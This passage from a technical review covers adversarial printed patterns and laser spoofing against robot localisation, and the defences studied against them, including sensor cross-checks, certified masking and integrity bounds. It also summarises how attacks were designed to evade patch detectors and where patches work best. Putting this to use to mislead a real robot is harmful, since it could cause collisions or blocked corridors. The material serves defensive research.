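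When the researchers simulated the attack on recorded drives, it caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87% of runs, compared with 23% for a stationary false wall. They also fired a real laser at a LiDAR indoors and recorded the data. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of runs on those recordings, but the researchers produced these runs by processing each recording 100 times with different random settings, not by carrying out 100 physical attacks.

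Two of the three SLAM systems in these tests already combined LiDAR with an IMU, and the attack still worked. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the inertial estimate separate. It compares the direction and speed of travel from SLAM with those from the IMU or wheels, and if they differ too much, it switches to the inertial estimate and restarts SLAM after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attacks. The detector needs tuning in advance, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult for an unknown route. It was also tested on large, abrupt errors, so the results don't show how well it would detect the slow bias that a printed patch might cause.

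IMUs can be attacked too. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes attacks that use sound to make the sensor's tiny moving parts resonate, and an electromagnetic attack that disrupts the connection between the IMU and a drone's flight controller. These attacks and the LiDAR attack require active equipment. An attacker could combine them with a poster to defeat a cross-check, but would have to disturb each sensor in a different way at the same time.

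### Counting independent evidence

Xu and colleagues warn that sensor fusion relies on most of the sensors working correctly. A simple majority vote is therefore dangerous when several sensors share a weakness. If the parcel robot has three forward-facing cameras and one gyroscope, a poster that misleads all three cameras causes them to outvote the gyroscope. The software should treat all the cameras as one source of evidence about the poster.

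| Check on a forward-facing camera | Can the same printed pattern mislead it? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera beside it | Yes, the view is nearly the same | Adds distance, but little independent evidence about motion |
| Earlier frames | Yes, if they also show the pattern | Independent only if they predate the pattern's appearance |
| Rear-facing camera | Only if the pattern enters its view too | May face a blank wall |
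| Wheel encoders | No | Slipping and poor heading |
| Separate inertial estimate | No | Useful for position for only a few seconds |
| Separate LiDAR estimate | Hardly, if the print is flat | Weak along plain corridors |
| Combined camera and IMU or LiDAR estimate | Yes, the camera can dominate | Depends on how the software weights the sensors |

For the parcel robot, the cheapest useful check is probably to estimate motion from a gyroscope and wheel encoders, without using the camera. This would quickly reveal a false turn or a false stop. It is less suited to detecting a false loop closure late in a long route, when the estimate itself has drifted. A LiDAR map or a rear-facing camera could reveal the false closure, unless the two places also have the same shape and look alike from behind.

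## What multi-view robustness requires and how to test it

Cross-checks between sensors can reveal many wrong estimates, but a delivery robot's operator needs to know whether the checks catch every dangerous error in time. Because an attacker chooses the pattern and where to put it, a system that copes with most posters on most routes may still fail at the place the attacker picks.

### An error limit for every route

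A precise requirement has to cover every pattern the designer allows for, every place where someone could put it, and every route past it. On each route, the pose error must stay smaller than the free space around the robot until the robot arrives, or until it has noticed the problem and come to a safe stop:

$$\max_{0\le t\le t_{\text{end}}}\frac{e_t(P,q,r)}{c_t(r)}<1\qquad\text{for all }P\in\mathcal P,\;q\in\mathcal Q,\;r\in\mathcal R$$

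Here $P$ is the pattern, $q$ its placement, $r$ the route, $e_t$ the position error towards the nearest obstacle, and $c_t$ the clearance in that direction. The time $t_{\text{end}}$ is when the robot arrives or has stopped after an alarm, so an alarm helps only if it comes early enough for the robot to brake. For attacks on distance measurements, $e_t$ would instead be the error in the obstacle's position.

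The set of allowed patterns $\mathcal P$ needs limits. No camera-only system could meet the requirement against a moving picture that fills its view, because such a picture can look exactly like the robot's own motion. A designer might limit $\mathcal P$ to one flat, stationary print of up to one square metre on any wall.

Most papers report averages, which can hide a violation of this requirement. Suppose a tester sends the parcel robot past a poster along 20 approach paths, in a corridor that leaves it 80 centimetres of clearance. The position error peaks at 5 centimetres on 19 of the paths and at 1.2 metres on the twentieth, which starts at a side door. The mean peak error is about 11 centimetres, and the robot passes safely on 95% of the paths. But it hits the wall every time it comes through the side door, and an attacker who has watched the robot would put the poster there.

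The requirement depends on the worst case, which published averages can obscure. In simulation, Lee and colleagues' flat slab lured the robot arm in 39.9% of runs on average, but the rate was 73% from nearly overhead and 10.6% at angles beyond 70 degrees. When Malone and colleagues tested the place-recognition network SALAD on unaltered images of Oxford, its median error was 1 metre and its mean error 1.8 metres, but its largest error was 1,793 metres. Lennon and colleagues' proposed robustness measure also averages over labels and a range of patch positions, which is reasonable for comparing attacks but does not measure the worst case.

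### Training on patterns seen from many views

*Adversarial training* adds attacked images to a model's training data, together with the correct answers. A multi-view version would solve

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E_S\left[\max_{P\in\mathcal P,\;v\in V}\ell\big(f_w(R(S,P;L,v)),y\big)\right]$$

where $w$ are the model's weights and the rest of the notation is as before. The inner step looks for the pattern and viewpoint that cause the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce it. No practical optimiser is certain to find the worst pattern, so the training guarantees nothing about patterns it has missed.

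*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) used a simpler version, which moves each patch around the image to find a damaging location. This made classifiers of small object and traffic-sign images significantly more robust without reducing their accuracy on clean images. Lyu and colleagues' fine-tuning of multi-camera detectors also helped, but they tested it only on the camouflage used in training, and neither study tested pose estimation.

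Viewpoint-robust training searches only over viewpoints, using scenes with no adversarial pattern. It could reduce errors at unusual angles, but it doesn't train the model on posters designed to mislead it from familiar angles. Neither kind of training applies to ORB-SLAM's corner detector, which has no learned weights.

### Finding and removing the patch

Another approach is to detect a patch and remove it from the image before localisation. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two such methods on optical flow. Both divide the image into overlapping blocks 16 pixels wide and flag those with unusually sharp changes in brightness. One method then darkens pixels in the flagged blocks, and the other paints over them using the surrounding colours.

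Both defences made all seven flow networks less accurate on clean driving images. For GMA, one of the most accurate, the average error rose from 0.61 pixels to 1.39 with one defence and 1.55 with the other. Under attack, the defended networks were also less robust than the undefended ones, with one exception. Scheurer and colleagues designed some of the attacks to evade the defences, by penalising sharp contrast in the patch and approximating the defence steps that give no gradient.

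The networks included PWC-Net, which TartanVO uses, but the study measured robustness only outside the patch's outline. A patch against TartanVO probably does much of its harm inside that outline, so the effect of these defences on odometry is unknown. The defences would probably suit corner-based systems even less, because door signs and notices also have sharp contrast, and a robot in a bare corridor needs these as landmarks.

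Learned detectors can miss patches that blend into their surroundings. In driving simulations, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained two networks to find patches. The networks removed noisy patterns completely but missed a mosaic that matched the scene around it. For robots that follow written instructions, *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that image compression and blurring gave limited protection. Its own method intervenes in the model's internal representations while the robot is running, without altering the image.

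### A certified defence step by step

A *certified* patch defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the answer on certain images. The proof holds even against attackers who know how the defence works. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the resulting labels.

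The masks must be large enough, and close enough together, for at least one of them to cover the whole patch wherever it is. If the image is $n$ pixels wide, the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and there are $k$ mask positions along each side, the spacing $s$ and mask width $m$ are

$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad m=p+s-1$$

For a 224-pixel image and a patch covering 2% of it, $p$ is about 32. Six positions along each side then give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart. The defence proceeds as follows:

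1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, keeps it in place, and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the labels now agree with the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

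The proof assumes that the classifier would label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One of the first masks covers the patch, so its label is correct and the labels in the first step cannot all agree on a wrong answer. A wrong minority label fails the second step because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second step, because the patch stays covered whichever second mask is added. The defence therefore never returns a wrong label for an image that meets this assumption.

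On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the defended classifier correctly classified 83.9% of clean images. The guarantee against a square patch covering 2% of the image held for 62.1%. Xiang and colleagues can check the condition only on images whose correct label they know, so the 62.1% describes a test set and can't be used to determine whether the image in front of a robot is protected. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images that already contain a patch, after deployment.

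### Why the guarantee does not cover a route

Guarantees become harder to obtain when the output is more complex than a single label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) applied the masking method to photographs containing several kinds of object, treating each kind as a separate yes-or-no question. On one benchmark, its average precision on clean images was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for an undefended model, but its guaranteed precision was 44.9%.

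A pose is harder still because it is a set of continuous numbers. Pose estimates from two masked images will almost always differ slightly, even when the images would give the same label, since each mask hides different landmarks. The software would have to accept estimates that agree within a tolerance, and the guarantee would hold only within a margin of error. These margins add up along a route. If each 10-centimetre step could be wrong by 0.1 degrees, the guarantee would still permit the steady bias that brings the parcel robot to the wall in less than 10 metres.

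The patch also grows in the image as the robot approaches. On the parcel robot's camera, a half-metre notice seen head-on fills more than 2% of the image once the robot is within about 2.4 metres. Larger masks would restore the coverage, but in a bare corridor they might hide most of the remaining landmarks.

Masking the current image also can't remove false points that are already in the map because of a poster. Even if 99% of frames were certified, the unprotected 1% could all come from the same short stretch of corridor, because neighbouring frames look alike.

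Some research certifies poses, but only for one image at a time. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses system-level requirements to set an allowed error for each *keypoint*, a known point such as the corner of a runway. It then checks these limits with standard tools for verifying classifiers. Setting the limits independently makes the result overly cautious, so *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) checks all the keypoints together.

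### Bounding the error that goes unnoticed

The second half of the requirement, noticing the problem and stopping, has a counterpart in aviation. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) calculate how wrong a camera-based pose could be without triggering an alarm. This bound, the *protection level*, holds with a chosen probability even if some measurements are faulty. When it exceeds the largest safe error, the *alert limit*, the system declares itself unavailable. For the parcel robot, the alert limit would be the clearance.

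For each component $j$ of the pose, the bound is

$$PL_j=g_j\lambda+k\sigma_j$$

The term $k\sigma_j$ allows for ordinary noise. In the other term, $\lambda$ measures the largest disagreement between keypoints that the fault test might still miss, and $g_j$ is the largest pose error that a fault can cause per unit of disagreement. In a simulated landing with the camera one kilometre from the runway, the bound on the error in distance along the approach was over 400 metres with four keypoints and about 32 metres with 20. Extra landmarks therefore improve fault detection as well as accuracy.

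A poster breaks the assumptions behind these figures. Bruvik and colleagues assume that keypoints fail independently, each with a probability of one in 10,000, and they consider at most two failures at once. A poster can corrupt dozens of features together. If the errors all fit the same false pose, there is no disagreement to detect. Without assumptions about the faults, the bound is infinite.

An adapted version of the software could treat all the features on a single surface as one potential fault and calculate a bound on how far the pose could shift if they were all wrong together. In a corridor where one poster supplies most of the corners, the bound would be very large, so the robot would stop. None of the studies described here tests this version.

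*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) found that an earlier bound of this type was more reliable on recorded drone flights than the usual margin of three standard deviations. It did not account for errors in the map or cover visual odometry. *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024) notes that such monitoring is well established for satellite navigation but has received little attention in visual navigation.

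### Mapping where a patch works

Testing multi-view robustness means finding the viewpoints where a pattern is effective. *AdvScene* calls these viewpoints the patch's *operational envelope*. The method starts with a patch designed for one view of an object in a scene reconstructed from photographs. To attach the patch, it recolours some of the soft blobs that make up the object's surface and adds new ones for fine detail. It keeps the new blobs on the surface and uses other views to check that the rest of the scene hasn't changed.

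The software then varies nine properties of the view, including distance, direction and zoom. It tries 91 values of each property with three versions of image noise, which makes 2,457 images per scene. The main tests covered 59 scenes centred on an object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs.

Rotating the camera about its line of sight had little effect on how well the patches worked, unlike changing its distance or direction. Larger patches had more effect but were still limited by distance and direction. In the driving scenes, the range of viewpoints from which the patches worked was lopsided, because a passing car sees a roadside sign from one side. This range also differed between two object detectors tested on the same views. A place that is safe for one robot may therefore be unsafe for another running different software.

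The table breaks down the researchers' comparison with printed patches by distance and angle. It shows how often each version fooled a classifier.

| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Patch pasted into the image | *AdvScene* rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
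| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All views | 45% | 52% | 46% |

The reported agreement of 99.3% compares only the overall rates, 45.3% and 46.0%, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the renderings overestimated the attack's effect by 15 to 17 percentage points, and simple pasting was slightly more accurate. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on near and medium distances. Testing an attack on a robot that approaches a poster also requires reliable results from further away.

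The main tests changed one property of the view at a time, whereas a robot driving past a poster changes its distance and angle together. They also judged every image separately and did not estimate poses. A localisation test could use the same reconstructions to render a robot's entire camera path with and without the pattern, then compare the estimated trajectories. The test could also be closed-loop, with the estimates steering the virtual camera. Changes in lighting, motion blur and printing errors would still need physical tests.

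### A test protocol

A test of the full requirement could follow these steps:

1. Define the allowed patterns, placements and routes in advance. Keep some routes and viewpoints out of the design of both the attack and the defence.
2. Drive each route with no pattern, with an ordinary poster, and with a shuffled copy of the adversarial pattern.
3. Search for the worst combination of pattern, placement and route in simulation, then print that pattern and repeat the dangerous cases in a real building.
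4. Let the robot steer by its own estimates while a separate system measures its true position.
5. Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and let them design a new pattern against it.
6. For each route, report the largest error relative to the clearance, the delay before the alarm, and the number of false alarms per hour of ordinary driving.

The search in the third step matters because random trials can easily miss rare failures. If a robot completes 30 random runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be almost 10%. Hefny and colleagues' test software already searches for the severity of rain, fog or camera damage at which a SLAM system fails. A similar search could vary a poster's size and position.

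A detector must raise the alarm while the robot still has time to react. In the earlier example of a 10-degree heading error, the robot has about 3.9 seconds before it must start reacting to avoid the wall, so even a detector that caught every attack would be too slow if it took five seconds.

The next table compares several studies with four of the items.

| Study | Comparison without the attack | Printed pattern | Closed loop | Attacker who knows the defence |
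|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemcovsky and colleagues, odometry patches | Plain, random and shuffled panels | No | In simulation | No defence tested |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues, AoR posters | Clean runs, and random pixels in edited images | Yes | One corridor test | No |
| Lee and colleagues, robot arm | In simulation | Yes | Yes | No defence tested |
| *AdvScene* | Same scenes without the patch | Yes, in seven scenes | No | No defence tested |
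| Malone and colleagues, place recognition | Random values | No | Simulated choice of speed | No |
| Scheurer and colleagues, optical flow | Clean images | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies meets all four, and only one, which did not involve a robot, includes an attacker who knows the defence. Lee and colleagues do not report running the real robot with an ordinary object in place of the adversarial one, so some of the missed goals in their physical test may have had other causes. Other causes are a less likely explanation for the arm moving to the adversarial object.

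Tests on new routes are also limited. Nemcovsky and colleagues held out some starting points for testing but used the same wall throughout. AdvScene tested new viewpoints but no continuous routes.

The definition of failure can change the result. In one analysis, Malone and colleagues treated the robot as lost once attacks had hit a set share of its images. Without a detector, the robot completed 75% to 95% of runs when the limit was half the images. With a limit of one third, it completed only 10% to 20% in a test of SALAD on the campus route. The clearance is a less arbitrary limit because it relates directly to a collision.

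### What false alarms and forced stops cost

The protocol has to count false alarms, because a robot that stopped at every poster would be safe but useless. The best simulated detector in Malone and colleagues' study raised a false alarm on 5% of clean images. If the parcel robot checked ten images a second and stopped at every alarm, it would stop about every two seconds.

If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the false stops to about one every 14 minutes. A detector that catches 95% of attacked images would still take about a third of a second, on average, to produce those three alarms. If each stop lasted 12 seconds, as relocalisation did in Xu and colleagues' corridor test, the robot would lose between 1% and 2% of its time. But a real detector may make the same mistake in every image of an ordinary poster, and the robot might then stop at that poster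 on every delivery.

If a robot stops whenever an alarm goes off, an attacker could design a pattern to trigger the alarm, which would block a corridor without causing any pose error. Stopping can also be dangerous for a drone or a vehicle in traffic.

International and US aviation standards make this trade-off explicit, according to Bruvik and colleagues. The standards require a bound on the position error. When the bound is too large, the system is withdrawn from use and the crew relies on other instruments. A looser bound keeps the system safe but makes it available less often. Bruvik and colleagues list spoofing, or deliberate deception with false signals, among the faults in satellite navigation. However, the method gives each fault a probability, which is hard to justify when an attacker chooses the time and place. None of the attack studies in the table measures its results against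 a robot safety standard, so they provide no agreed limit on how much deception a delivery robot should withstand.
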